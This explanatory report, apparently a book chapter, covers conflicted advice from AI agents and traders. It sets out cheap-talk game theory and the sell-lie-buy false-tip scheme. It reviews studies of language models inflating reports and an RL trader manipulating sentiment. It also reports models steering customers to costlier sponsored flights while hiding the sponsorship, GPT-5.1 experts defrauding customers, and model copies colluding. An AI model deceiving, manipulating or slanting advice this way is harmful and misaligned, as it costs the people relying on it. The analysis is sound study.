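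| Incentives | False recommendations of A | False recommendations of B | Followers accepting A | Followers accepting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 for either product | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| $10 for A, $5 for B | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Half the advisers on each scheme, followers not told which | Unequal pay: 56%; equal pay: 13% | Unequal pay: 19%; equal pay: 51% | 52% | 72% |
| $8 for either, but B worth at most $5 | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

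With equal commissions, followers accepted 79% of recommendations overall, well above the 50% expected without communication. When A paid advisers a higher commission, followers became too suspicious of it and accepted it only 45% of the time. Given how often advisers lied, a follower who cared only about expected earnings should have accepted it 68% of the time.

Hiding the commissions gave a reason to lie even to advisers who earned the same amount for selling A or B. Followers distrusted recommendations for A, so advisers could improve their chance of a sale by recommending B. When A was better, these equally paid advisers still recommended B about half the time. Followers didn't discount recommendations for B enough to account for this.

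Paying advisers equally for both products didn't guarantee honest advice either. When B was worth at most $5, followers already leaned toward A, and advisers told them what they were inclined to believe. An adviser with no favorite product may still recommend the one its follower already prefers.

The 40 advisers varied widely in their willingness to lie. Seven lied at least 80% of the time when lying paid, and eight lied less than 20% of the time. Followers still benefited from this imperfect advice. They earned about $28 on average from the four rounds that counted for payment, while always taking the outside option would have earned them $20. They would have earned $37.50 if every adviser had been honest and they had responded accordingly.

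Participants in a session learned from one another, so Chung and Harbaugh counted each session as a single observation, which left them with only four. Everyone also went through the incentives in the same order, so some of the differences may reflect learning. Still, the predicted differences in lying appeared in all four sessions.

### Language models in the Crawford-Sobel game

Human advice is more informative than the theory predicts, partly because people are reluctant to lie, but a language model may not share that reluctance. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Truthful AI Advisors* by having eight models play the adviser in the Crawford-Sobel game. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B.

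Each prompt gave the model the true value of x, its bias and its goal in the game, and asked for one short message. The researchers used biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, with 200 values of x for each combination of model, bias and prompt wording. They made 39,569 calls, including later variations.

The score measures how much the messages revealed about x, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its value to the nearest twentieth of the range). The table compares the models' average scores with the score for the most informative equilibrium. It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its outputs.

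| Bias | Intervals in equilibrium | Score in equilibrium | Models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact truth | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, but always far more than an equilibrium adviser would. At a bias of 0.12, they scored about 4.5 times as high as that adviser. It made little difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the model to maximize its own payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than they would in equilibrium.

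However, the models typically reported x plus their bias, b, rather than x itself. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of x + b. Whether this counts as lying is debatable, because a bare "0.52" could be a claim about x or a suggested action. Either way, this exaggeration isn't stable in the Crawford-Sobel model, because a follower who knows the bias can subtract it.

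The researchers then told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%, and the four non-reasoning models almost never. At a bias of 0.01, this hint lowered the reasoning models' information scores to between 0.523 and 0.572, close to the equilibrium score of 0.529.

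This doesn't prove that the reasoning models worked out the equilibrium. The formula for the boundaries is standard, and the models may have seen it in training. When asked for two more intervals than any equilibrium can have, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so more than 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 usually accepted the impossible number, so it may have been following instructions without checking them.

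An error in the analysis initially hid the effect of the hint. The study used a statistical program called a decoder, rather than human followers, which learned to estimate x from the messages. It fitted a single line relating the first number in each message to x, which worked for messages like "0.52". But after the hint, some messages gave a range, such as 0.51 to 0.74, while others contained only "Interval 7", and the decoder treated these as 0.51 and 7 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the decoder gave it a score of 0.170 and counted two intervals.

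Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected the decoder to treat each format separately, which raised the score to 0.540 and the count to six. The information scores after the hint depend on this corrected decoder. The researchers measured how often models named correct intervals by checking the text of the messages directly, without a fitted program, so those rates don't depend on the decoder.

### Correcting for the bias

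Suppose the true value is x and an adviser reports x + b. A follower who knows b can subtract it and recover x. One who takes the report at face value will be too high by b, and one who subtracts the wrong amount will be off by the difference between that amount and b.

A credulous follower, who takes each report at face value, does fairly well in this game. With a bias of 0.12, the squared error is 0.12², or about 0.014, compared with 0.035 for a sophisticated follower in the best equilibrium with a strategic adviser and 0.083 for someone who ignores the advice. But the credulous follower also takes the action the adviser wants every time. If a million people follow the same agent this way, they all make the same error in the same direction, and the operator profits from all of them.

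Subtracting the bias is harder outside the experiment. The decoder learned its correction from messages paired with the true values of x, which a person asking for investment advice rarely has. That person also doesn't know the adviser's b. They may learn that an agent earns a commission without learning how much the commission changes its advice.

The results are also weak evidence of what these models would do if vagueness benefited them. A prompt assigned them their payoff, and nothing happened to them if they did badly. They answered each question once, without seeing how followers responded. The decoder had already learned to undo the exaggeration, so hiding information could only hurt the adviser. At a bias of 0.12, the adviser's average loss is 0.014 under full revelation and 0.050 under the equilibrium intervals. The hint raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model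 and bias. Openness gave the models a better payoff here, so it isn't strong evidence that they are honest.

Simulations of simpler programs give some idea of what happens when advisers learn from their payoffs. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023), an adviser and a follower both learned the game by trial and error. They settled into equilibrium play, and the adviser revealed less as its bias increased. At intermediate biases, it revealed as much as in the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one.

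*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studied a learning adviser facing a follower who always knows its current strategy and responds optimally. An unbiased adviser learned to communicate even when its messages started out meaningless, and in simulations it delivered at least 98% of the benefit of full honesty. The paper proved that a biased adviser's behavior never settles down. In simulations, the biased adviser typically sent one message for all high values of x, while for lower values it came close to revealing x but kept inflating its reports. The follower kept adjusting, and both adviser and follower did better than in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium.

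Calvano and colleagues used an adviser that stores its estimates in a table, which is much simpler than a language model. But an operator that keeps whichever prompt earns the most, like the company in the earlier example, produces similar learning. A follower who had worked out how much the adviser exaggerated last month would then correct by the wrong amount.

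## When does an adviser that already holds the asset tell the truth?

The adviser in the Crawford-Sobel game has a fixed bias, but an adviser that trades can choose its bias. It profits if the price rises after it buys an asset, or if the price falls after it *sells short*. (A short seller borrows an asset and sells it, then *covers* by buying it back and returning it.) If it takes either position before giving advice, it gains when followers believe it, so its advice is informative only if it chose the position because of what it knew.

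As in the earlier example, the agent's signal is right 80% of the time, but the asset is now worth 0 or 1 instead of 0 or 100, so it trades at 0.5. The agent has received good news, so the asset is worth 0.8 on average. The agent can own or owe at most one unit at a time. Its trades are too small to affect the price, but if followers believe its announcements, the price moves to 0.8 after good news and to 0.2 after bad news.

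### The profit from a false tip

An honest agent buys at 0.5, announces the good news and sells at 0.8, earning 0.3. It would earn the same on average by keeping quiet and holding the asset until everyone learned its value, so the announcement only means it earns the profit sooner.

Klumpp (2006), in *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders*, describes a scheme that earns more:

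1. The agent sells a unit short at 0.5.
2. It announces that its signal is bad, and the price falls to 0.2.
3. It covers at 0.2, earning 0.3.
4. It buys another unit at 0.2 and waits for the truth. The unit is worth 0.8 on average, so the agent earns another 0.6.

The total is 0.9, three times what the agent would earn by being honest. An agent with a bad signal can do the reverse by buying, announcing good news, and then selling both its own unit and a borrowed one at 0.8.

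Followers who understand the scheme ignore the agent's advice. If announcing bad news lowered the price at all, an agent with a good signal would do better by lying than by telling the truth. Followers wouldn't gain by doing the opposite of what the agent recommends either, because the agent would then switch its messages. So in equilibrium, a single tip from one such trader contains no information.

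An agent that is barred from trading before it speaks can still profit by lying. If it has good news, it could announce bad news and then buy at 0.2, earning 0.6, while an honest agent would have to pay 0.8 and would earn nothing. Klumpp credits this result to Benabou and Laroque (1992), who also show that a trader can be credible if it might be honest by nature or if it has a reputation to build.

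Liars can profit when followers can't tell them from honest advisers. Suppose three-quarters of advisers always report their signals truthfully and the rest use the scheme. When an adviser announces bad news, its signal was good with probability one in four, so the price falls only to 0.35, which is the right price given what followers know. A liar with a good signal still earns 0.15 from the short sale and 0.45 from buying afterward, or 0.6 in total. If only half of advisers were honest, followers would learn nothing from the announcement and the price would stay at 0.5.

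Real investors are sometimes more trusting than this. In 2018, a false report alleged that the real-estate company Farmland Partners had fabricated 310% of its previous year's earnings. The share price fell by over 40% in a day (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). Research on merger rumors in the press found that most prove false (summarized in CFA Institute, 2016). Investors don't fully allow for this, so prices overreact and then reverse. The last step of the scheme makes money from this kind of reversal.

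Lying isn't always profitable. *On the Profitability of Rumors* (Gelsomini, 2024) shows that an amateur analyst may be unable to make any trading profit by spreading rumors, depending partly on how likely a rumor is to be noise.

### How soon the adviser has to close its position

Most of the profit from lying comes from buying cheaply and waiting for the truth to come out, so an agent that can't wait that long has much less to gain from lying. *Stock Market Rumors and Credibility* (Schmidt, 2020) builds a cheap-talk model around this point, in which the sender's honesty depends on its investment horizon and on how much research its followers do themselves.

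Suppose that after hearing the tip, followers uncover the agent's real signal one time in four. When they do, the price goes to 0.8 whatever the agent said. The table shows what an agent with a good signal earns on average if followers believe it the rest of the time.

| | Tells the truth | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Must close its position at once | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Can wait until the truth comes out | 0.30 | 0.60 |

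An agent that lies and must close its position at once gains 0.3 three times in four and loses 0.3 when followers uncover the signal, so its average gain is 0.15. If it can wait, a successful lie gains 0.9 and a failed one still loses 0.3, so the average gain is 0.6.

If followers did no research, the agent that must close its position at once would earn 0.3 whether it lied or told the truth, so a short horizon alone gives it no reason to prefer the truth. Even a small chance that followers will uncover its signal makes honesty more profitable for it. The agent that can wait prefers honesty only if followers uncover the signal more than half the time. Schmidt explains in *Why Investors Trade on Unverified Rumors*, a summary of the research, that a true rumor has the largest short-term effect on the price because later information agrees with it.

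The agent in the example can take either position after seeing its signal. A swindler who talks up a token and then dumps it also has a short horizon, but already owns the token. Suppose instead that the agent already owns a unit, can't sell short, must sell by the time the tip has moved the price, and gets a bad signal. It could sell immediately for 0.5. If it announced good news first, it could sell at 0.8 three times in four and at 0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.65, so it would lie.

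This agent would be honest if it could sell short. It could sell its own unit and a borrowed one at 0.5, announce the bad news, and buy a unit back at 0.2 to repay the loan. That would leave it with 0.8, more than the 0.65 from lying. An adviser that can profit only from rising prices can't gain from bad news in this way.

Schmidt tested the model on newspaper articles about takeover rumors. The source of a rumor is usually unknown, so Schmidt estimated the source's likely horizon from how quickly the institutions that owned the target's stock turned over their portfolios. When turnover was high, which suggests a short horizon, rumors were more likely to be followed by real bids and the market reacted to them more strongly.

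The paper calls this evidence suggestive, and it is indirect because nobody knows whether the owners started the rumors. Short-term investors may also tend to buy into likely takeover targets, and rumors about those companies would come true more often whoever spread them.

Even when rumors are credible, followers may hear them too late. Pound and Zeckhauser (1990), in *Clearly Heard on the Street*, found that trading on published takeover rumors earned no excess returns on average.

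*Trading on Hearsay*, by Halim, Riyanto and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment that directly controlled the sender's horizon. One participant, the influencer, had private information about an asset and sent followers a cheap-talk message before they traded. Followers traded in the direction of the message when the influencer had a short horizon and ignored it when the horizon was long. As a result, only short-term influencers could move the price.

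Wang (2024), in *Essays on social interaction and market fragmentation in experimental finance*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Short-term senders were more likely to tell the truth, and followers trusted them more over time. Long-term senders tended to deceive. The incentive to be honest was stronger in a continuous auction, where participants trade throughout the session, than in a call auction, which collects orders and executes them together. Wang attributes this to the continuous market's greater transparency.

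Halim and colleagues found that prices reflected the asset's value equally well whichever horizon the influencer had, so the honest messages did not make the market better informed overall. This may be because long-term influencers' trades revealed what their messages didn't.

### Many informed traders

Klumpp shows that competition can also make traders honest. Suppose several agents each have an independent signal that is right 80% of the time, and followers believe all of them. One agent has a good signal and considers the sell-lie-buy scheme while the others tell the truth.

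The lie lowers the price less when there is one other agent. The other agent also has a good signal 68% of the time, and then the two reports cancel out and the price stays at 0.5. The rest of the time, both announce bad news and the price falls to about 0.06. The average price after the lie is 0.36, compared with 0.20 when the agent is alone. The table extends this calculation to four agents, leaving out noise traders.

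| Informed agents | Average price after one lies | Average profit from lying | Average profit from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

With four agents, the average price after a lie is above 0.5, so the short sale loses money. The agent expects the others' reports to push the price up, and its own report is too weak to prevent that. It does better by buying, and once it has bought, it gains if the price rises, so it has no reason to hide its good news.

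As the number of agents grows, the price after their announcements gets close to the asset's true value. Each agent then has almost nothing to gain by waiting and makes nearly all its profit by taking the right position before the announcements. Klumpp proves that with enough informed traders and little enough noise trading, there is an equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly whether their signal is good or bad.

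However, traders can't credibly report how confident they are. An agent that bought on a 60% reliable signal profits more if followers think the signal was 90% reliable, because the price then rises further. Every buyer has this incentive, so followers ignore claims of confidence and treat each report as having average reliability.

This can lead followers to the wrong conclusion. Suppose half of all signals are 90% reliable and half are 60% reliable, for an average of 75%. One agent with a 90% signal says "buy" and two with 60% signals say "sell". Someone who knew how reliable each signal was would put the chance that the asset is worth 1 at 80%. Followers who treat all three reports as 75% reliable would put it at 25%. The problem fades as the number of traders grows, because correct reports eventually outnumber incorrect ones by a wide margin.

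If the asset could have many possible values, followers may learn only whether it is worth more or less than its price, even from a very large number of reports. For example, they may be sure that a token is too cheap without knowing whether it is worth 5% more than its price or five times as much.

Klumpp's result also requires the traders' errors to be independent. Four agents that run on the same model and read the same data may all make the same mistake, so their four reports may contain no more information than one. If followers treat four good reports as independent, they will push the price to 0.996 when the asset is worth only 0.8.

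Copies of one model may also decide to lie together. One false report among four has a limited effect, but four false reports can move the price at least as far as a single trusted adviser can. Each copy then earns 0.9, or 1.29 if followers mistake the copies for independent sources. A follower who sees a dozen agents recommending the same token therefore needs to know how many separate sources of information the agents use and how many separate operators run them.

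The traders in this model are also too small to move the price by trading. Klumpp notes that larger traders would probably spread their purchases over time in smaller blocks, which would give them less reason to reveal their information early. Even with small traders, the model still has a babbling equilibrium, in which advice carries no information and listeners ignore it.

### Telling part of the truth

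An adviser can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing what to emphasize or leave out. In *Speculation with Information Disclosure*, Pasquariello and Wang (2024) study a speculator whose announcement mixes facts about an asset with information about its own holdings. They have in mind fund managers who "talk their book", or promote what they own.

The speculator in the model cares about both its long-term trading profit and the short-term value of what it already holds. A fund manager may care about short-term value because the fund's current value affects their pay. A short seller may worry that a temporary price rise will force them to close their position early.

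This concern affects how the speculator trades even when it says nothing. If it gives the two goals equal weight, for each unit it holds beyond what the market expects, it buys an extra half unit to support the price. These purchases reduce its long-term profit.

An announcement can support the price more cheaply. Before learning anything, the speculator commits to publishing a weighted average of the asset's value and its own holding, and everyone knows the weights. Suppose the weights are equal, the two quantities are independent and equally variable, and the published figure is 2 above normal. The market's best guess is that the value and the holding are each 2 above normal. But the holding might instead be 4 above normal and the value unchanged. The market can't tell these cases apart, so it raises its estimate of the asset's value by 2 in both.

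The market is right on average, since the same announcement makes it underestimate the asset when the speculator holds less than usual. The announcement also contains real information, and Pasquariello and Wang find that prices become more informative, though more volatile. The speculator gives up some of its advantage over other traders, but in the model it always gains more than it loses.

The paper's evidence comes from mutual funds' statements in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times* and the *New York Times*. Funds talked about stocks in their portfolios more often when their managers probably had stronger short-term incentives, and those stocks became easier to trade. This fits the model, but it doesn't show how much a fund exaggerated in any particular statement.

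*A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (Gao and Lu, 2024) considers an investor who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. In the paper's example, the investor collects receipts from a coffee chain and finds that customers are buying fewer items per order. This could mean that existing customers are losing interest, or that the chain is attracting new customers who place small orders. The investor may also find evidence about which explanation is right.

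Suppose the stock trades at $100 and would fall to $60 if the investor published only the receipts. The investor takes a position, publishes a report and then closes the position. What it publishes depends on how much the company is worth given all the evidence:

| Value given all the evidence | Profit from publishing everything | Profit from publishing only the receipts | What the investor does |
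|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $70 | $40 | Sells short and publishes everything |
| $110 | $10 | $40 | Sells short and publishes only the receipts |
| $150 | $50 | $40 | Buys and publishes everything |

In the middle case, the investor knows that the company is worth more than its price, but sells short and publishes an entirely true report that makes the price fall. The investor hides the additional evidence whenever the full value is between $60 and $140, because the complete evidence would move the price by less than $40.

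Investors who read the report know the author may be hiding something, and the $60 price already reflects that chance. But they can't tell an author who is hiding evidence from one who never found any.

Gao and Lu's investor speaks after taking a position and publishes the most dramatic news, because it wants the price to move as far as possible. The trader in Allmis and colleagues' model speaks before buying, so it hides extreme news to discourage competitors.

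Outside research makes hiding evidence riskier. Suppose the price after a partial report stays at $60, and there is a one-in-four chance that the full value becomes public before the investor closes its position. If the company is worth $130, publishing only the receipts earns $22.50 on average, while publishing everything earns $30, so the investor publishes everything. At $110, publishing only the receipts still earns more, at $27.50 on average compared with $10. In the full model, the price after a partial report falls further as outside research improves, because investors publish more of their good news and what they hide is worse on average.

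The target company could correct a misleading report, but it often doesn't. Gao and Lu cite research by Brendel and Ryans in which 31% of companies responded to reports by activist short sellers, and 12% responded by disclosing more information. In the model, a company's silence looks worse when companies are better informed, so a one-sided report can lower the price further. Making companies better informed therefore doesn't necessarily reduce misleading reports.

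The model also implies that readers should react less to a thin report when the investor is skilled. A skilled investor is more likely to have found other evidence, so its absence from the report is more suspicious. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that can search thousands of documents but publishes only one warning sign.

### What to ask about a position

Followers often learn little from the direction of the adviser's position. In the sell-lie-buy scheme, the agent is short when it announces bad news, just as an honest agent with bad news would be. Gao and Lu's results are the same whether or not the investor discloses its position, because readers can work out the direction from the report. Direction is more useful when it conflicts with the advice. An adviser that owns a token and warns people not to buy it will lose money on its holding if they listen, although it may be planning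 to buy more at the lower price.

Knowing the size of the adviser's position helps followers separate its information from its interests. In the example from Pasquariello and Wang's model, someone who knew that the holding was 4 above normal could work out that the asset's value hadn't changed. For an AI agent, the relevant total includes the operator's other accounts. The position's size relative to the market also matters, because an adviser that owns a large share of a token can't easily sell it without lowering the price.

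The date of purchase shows whether an agent's position could reflect the information in its tip. An agent that bought after reading new evidence has acted on it, but one that bought a year ago wants the price to rise whatever the evidence shows. A recent purchase doesn't prove honesty, because a liar also buys shortly before giving the tip.

Which lies can be profitable depends on when the adviser exits its position. An adviser that must close its position soon can't profit from the price reversal after a false tip. If followers can also check its claims and it was free to take either side, it has good reason to be honest. An adviser that calls itself a long-term investor may be less trustworthy if it can also trade right after the tip. In the original example, an agent that has bought at 0.5 and can't trade again until the truth comes out expects to earn 0.3 whatever it says, so it gains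 nothing by lying. A lock-up can therefore matter, but only if it covers every account through which the adviser or its operator could trade.

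## What have AI agents done when slanted advice paid?

The language models that played the Crawford-Sobel game had nothing to gain by hiding information. In other studies, the AI agent or the company that runs it could profit from slanted advice. Many language models will recommend a far more expensive product when their operator asks them to favor it. Weaker evidence suggests that a trading agent can learn to profit from the posts it publishes. People who bought tokens tied to AI agents have lost a lot of money, but those losses are weak evidence about whether the agents' advice was honest.

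### A trading agent that also writes posts

In a *pump and dump*, someone who owns an asset makes false or exaggerated claims about it, then sells once the price has risen. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) examined whether a trading program could discover a similar scheme without being told to.

The simulated market replayed real Nasdaq orders from five days for eight stocks and one exchange-traded fund. Two programs traded alongside the recorded orders:

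- The *trader* learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. About every 30 seconds it chose how many shares to buy or sell, and it also chose a number from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). Its reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio.
- The *reader* looked at a sample of social media posts about once a minute. It used a language model to classify each post as positive, neutral or negative, then traded in the direction of the prevailing tone. It did not learn from its results.

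Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, wrote the posts in the feed from the recorded orders. In one version, the trader could add posts of its own. Llama wrote these too, from a prompt that gave it the role of an opinionated stock analyst, a list of recent orders, and a feeling about the stock that matched the number the trader had chosen. After the trader chose a very high number for Apple, for example, Llama described a run of sell orders as a sign of investors' confidence.

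The trader had no information about what its number meant, and Llama had none about the trader's holdings, so neither could have deceived anyone deliberately. If they manipulated the market together, they did so without intent. That is a problem for the law because, according to Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), the doctrine of market manipulation has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead.

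To test whether the trader used its posts, Byrd ran the market with both programs present, 180 times without the trader's posts and 180 times with them in the feed. The table averages the results across the nine securities for an hour of trading.

| | Without the trader's posts | With the trader's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's profit | $533 | $803 |
| Reader's loss | $17 | $20 |

The trader's profit rose by about 50%, and the reader's loss rose by 14%. The trader did better in seven of the nine securities and worse in Google and Palantir. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to set the tone of its posts so that the reader would trade in a direction that helped the trader.

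That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The trader gained $270 while the reader lost only about $2.50 more, so hardly any of the extra profit came directly from the reader. The reader's trades may have moved prices in the trader's favor, at the expense of recorded orders that couldn't react. The trader's results also often varied by more than $1,500 from one run to another. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that, if the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six. Both versions used the same five days, so a matched comparison might be more conclusive, but Byrd doesn't report one.

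Byrd also doesn't report whether the trader's posts were positive when it owned shares and negative when it was short, which would be the most direct sign of a pump and dump. Byrd measured the trader's profit on the same hour of data it had practiced on. When it traded without the reader, its average profit fell from over $500 in that hour to about $20 in a half-hour period later the same day. So even if the posts did help, the trader may have learned only what worked in that hour.

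The reader was also easy to manipulate because it could never learn to distrust the feed. Byrd suggests replacing it with a program that learns, to see how much manipulation it would take before the program ignored the posts. Cheap-talk theory suggests that the program would eventually ignore them if they contained whatever suited the trader.

### When the operator asks for it

Byrd's trader slanted its posts without being told to. A company that wants slanted advice from a language model can ask for it in the system prompt.

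In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking website. In the system prompt, they named three sponsoring airlines and asked the model to favor them. One version of the prompt told the model to prioritize displaying the sponsors' flights, and another told it to try to guide customers toward buying them. The model then had to recommend one of two broadly similar economy flights to a customer flying from New York to Mumbai. The unsponsored flight cost between $500 and $699, and the sponsored one between $1,200 and $1,500. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, level of reasoning and type of customer.

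Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows the results for five of the models and how often they failed to disclose a sponsorship in a second test.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
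| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

In the second test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Every model mentioned the sponsored alternative at least some of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the customer and whether the model reasoned first. The last column covers only the responses that mentioned the sponsored flight.

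This advice cost customers much more than it earned the operator. At the middle of each price range, the sponsored flight cost $750 more than the unsponsored one. In one variation, the prompt stated a commission of 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price. At 10%, the operator would earn about $135 from the sale.

#### Whose motive it was

The models earned nothing, so their advice can't show that they were greedy. They could have just been obeying the prompt. But the prompt made a request and left the choice to them, and their choices varied widely.

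Varying the commission helps test motive, because a model trying to raise the operator's revenue should have recommended the sponsored flight more often at 20% than at 1%. Most models responded weakly or inconsistently to the commission and more reliably to the customer's wealth. Gemini 3 Pro's recommendations depended strongly on wealth and hardly at all on the commission. These results look more like instruction-following than pursuit of money, although the test is less informative about models that nearly always chose the sponsored flight, since their recommendations barely varied.

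Another test gave the models a clearer reason to refuse. A user was short of money, in one case for a younger brother's insulin. The system prompt included an instruction to promote two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when the model believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them at most 1% of the time, while the other nine models tested did so at least 60% of the time.

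A model that avoided one kind of promotion often engaged in another. When the sponsors were homework-help services and the user needed help with a math problem, GPT-5.1 solved the problem and never mentioned a sponsor. Claude 4.5 Opus also solved it, but mentioned a sponsor in 25% of its responses. Someone who has seen a model give impartial advice about one product therefore can't assume its advice about the next will be impartial.

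#### Richer and poorer customers

The prompt described some customers as well off, such as a neurosurgeon or a partner at a consulting firm, and others as poorer, such as a warehouse worker or a single parent. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of the wealthier customers and 49% of the poorer ones. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

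Reasoning before answering widened the difference between wealthier and poorer customers. It raised the rate for wealthier customers by 17.5 points and lowered it for poorer ones by 9, though the second change could be due to chance. So a model that thinks for longer doesn't necessarily give less slanted advice. A model may have reasoned that a neurosurgeon can afford to lose $750, even though the neurosurgeon got nothing in return.

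The poorer customers were mostly dealing with emergencies at home, while the wealthier ones were going to a concert, a retreat or a vacation, so models may have been responding partly to the urgency of the trip. However, wealth also affected most models' recommendations when the researchers stated it as a number. When the customer had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, models still recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time.

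#### True statements and missing ones

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the price, length or stops of either flight. The models slanted their advice through emphasis and omission, like the investor in Gao and Lu's model who publishes only some of the evidence. In at least 93% of the cases where Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight, it described that flight more favorably than the one the customer had asked for. Claude 4.5 Opus did this in at most 4% of such cases.

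Averaged across models, responses that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time and the sponsorship 65% of the time. Older models such as GPT-3.5 left out the price most often. The prompt didn't ask the models to reveal the sponsorship or keep it secret, so their silence isn't good evidence that they planned to conceal it, though a customer would be equally uninformed either way. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often of the five models in the table, but it was also the least likely to disclose the sponsorship.

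Instructions to put the customer first helped with many models, but not all. With an added sentence telling them to act only in the customer's best interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended the sponsored flight *more* often, in many cases over 90% of the time. The paper does not explain why.

These experiments used invented customers who couldn't complain, compare prices elsewhere or stop using the website. Real operators have some reason to keep their customers, so they might write prompts that push sponsored products less hard. They could also train a model to favor sponsors instead of prompting it to, which the researchers didn't test.

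### Without an instruction to cheat

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied how a model behaves when it could gain by misleading a customer but hasn't been told to. They had copies of GPT-5.1 play experts and customers in a market for repairs. Economists call repairs *credence goods* because the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer often can't tell whether the seller provided it. Medical and financial advice have the same problem.

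Each customer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the expert could tell which. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and fixed either problem. A cheap one cost 2 and fixed only the small problem. The customer gained 10 if the treatment worked and paid the expert whether it worked or not. Customers who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

In the version with no rules, a selfish expert does best by always giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. The repair then works half the time, so a customer who expects this values it at 5 on average. At a price of 3 the customer keeps 2, which is better than staying out, but at a price of 4 the customer keeps only 1, which is worse. Experts can therefore attract customers only by charging very little, and half the problems go unfixed.

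Some experts received an explicit goal in their prompts and others received none. Those without one tried to defraud customers when they could, as did those told to be selfish. In single-round markets, fraud almost disappeared among experts told to care about equal outcomes or everyone's total gains. Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down until most customers bought, but experts without either of these two goals kept cheating.

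GPT-5.1 did not protect itself well as a customer either. In one version, experts had to charge for the treatment they actually gave. An expert that charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one then makes a profit of 1 on either, so it has no reason to choose the wrong one. Equal commissions favor honesty for the same reason in Chung and Harbaugh's game. But the GPT-5.1 customers considered the prices and ignored the expert's profit on each treatment, so the rule worked no better than having no rules. A person who sends an AI agent to deal with a conflicted adviser may therefore need to check that the agent considers the adviser's incentives.

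The experiment shows that describing the payoffs can be enough to get dishonest advice from an agent, even if the operator doesn't ask for it. It doesn't show that GPT-5.1 would cheat a real client. The instructions called the participants "Player A" and "Player B", listed their payoffs, and told each agent that all the others were AI agents too, so a model could reasonably treat this as a game to win.

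### Agents with their own tokens

Since late 2024, developers have launched many AI agents alongside crypto tokens that the public can buy. An agent that attracts attention can raise the price of its token, so developers who hold the token may profit even if the agent's trading ideas are worthless.

AIXBT publishes trading suggestions. In November 2025, 421,080 wallets held its token, but the agent managed only $3,393. Truth Terminal, which Marino and Juels call Terminal of Truths, became known for promoting a token called GOAT. The largest project was ai16z, later renamed ElizaOS, whose token reached a total value of $2.7 billion in January 2025. Its treasury, the pool of assets the agent was supposed to invest, peaked at $23 million.

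*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) used blockchain records to work out who made money. Yu and Sui are affiliated with Pantera Capital, a crypto investor, and Zhao with Ava Labs, a blockchain company. The paper's figures make both firms' industry look bad, which is some reason to trust them. Its interpretation, that the losses reflect an immature market rather than a flawed idea, is more convenient for that industry.

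The figures cover 11 projects on the Solana blockchain and 925,323 wallets that held their tokens. They include Truth Terminal and ai16z but not AIXBT, which runs on a different blockchain. By the end of February 2026, the treasuries had a net gain of $34.3 million, some of it unrealized, while token holders had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. About 62% of the wallets had lost money. Of the 28% that had made money, the top 1% (2,590 wallets) received 81.4% of all gains, which was $1.81 billion, or an average of about $700,000 each.

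#### Who lost the money

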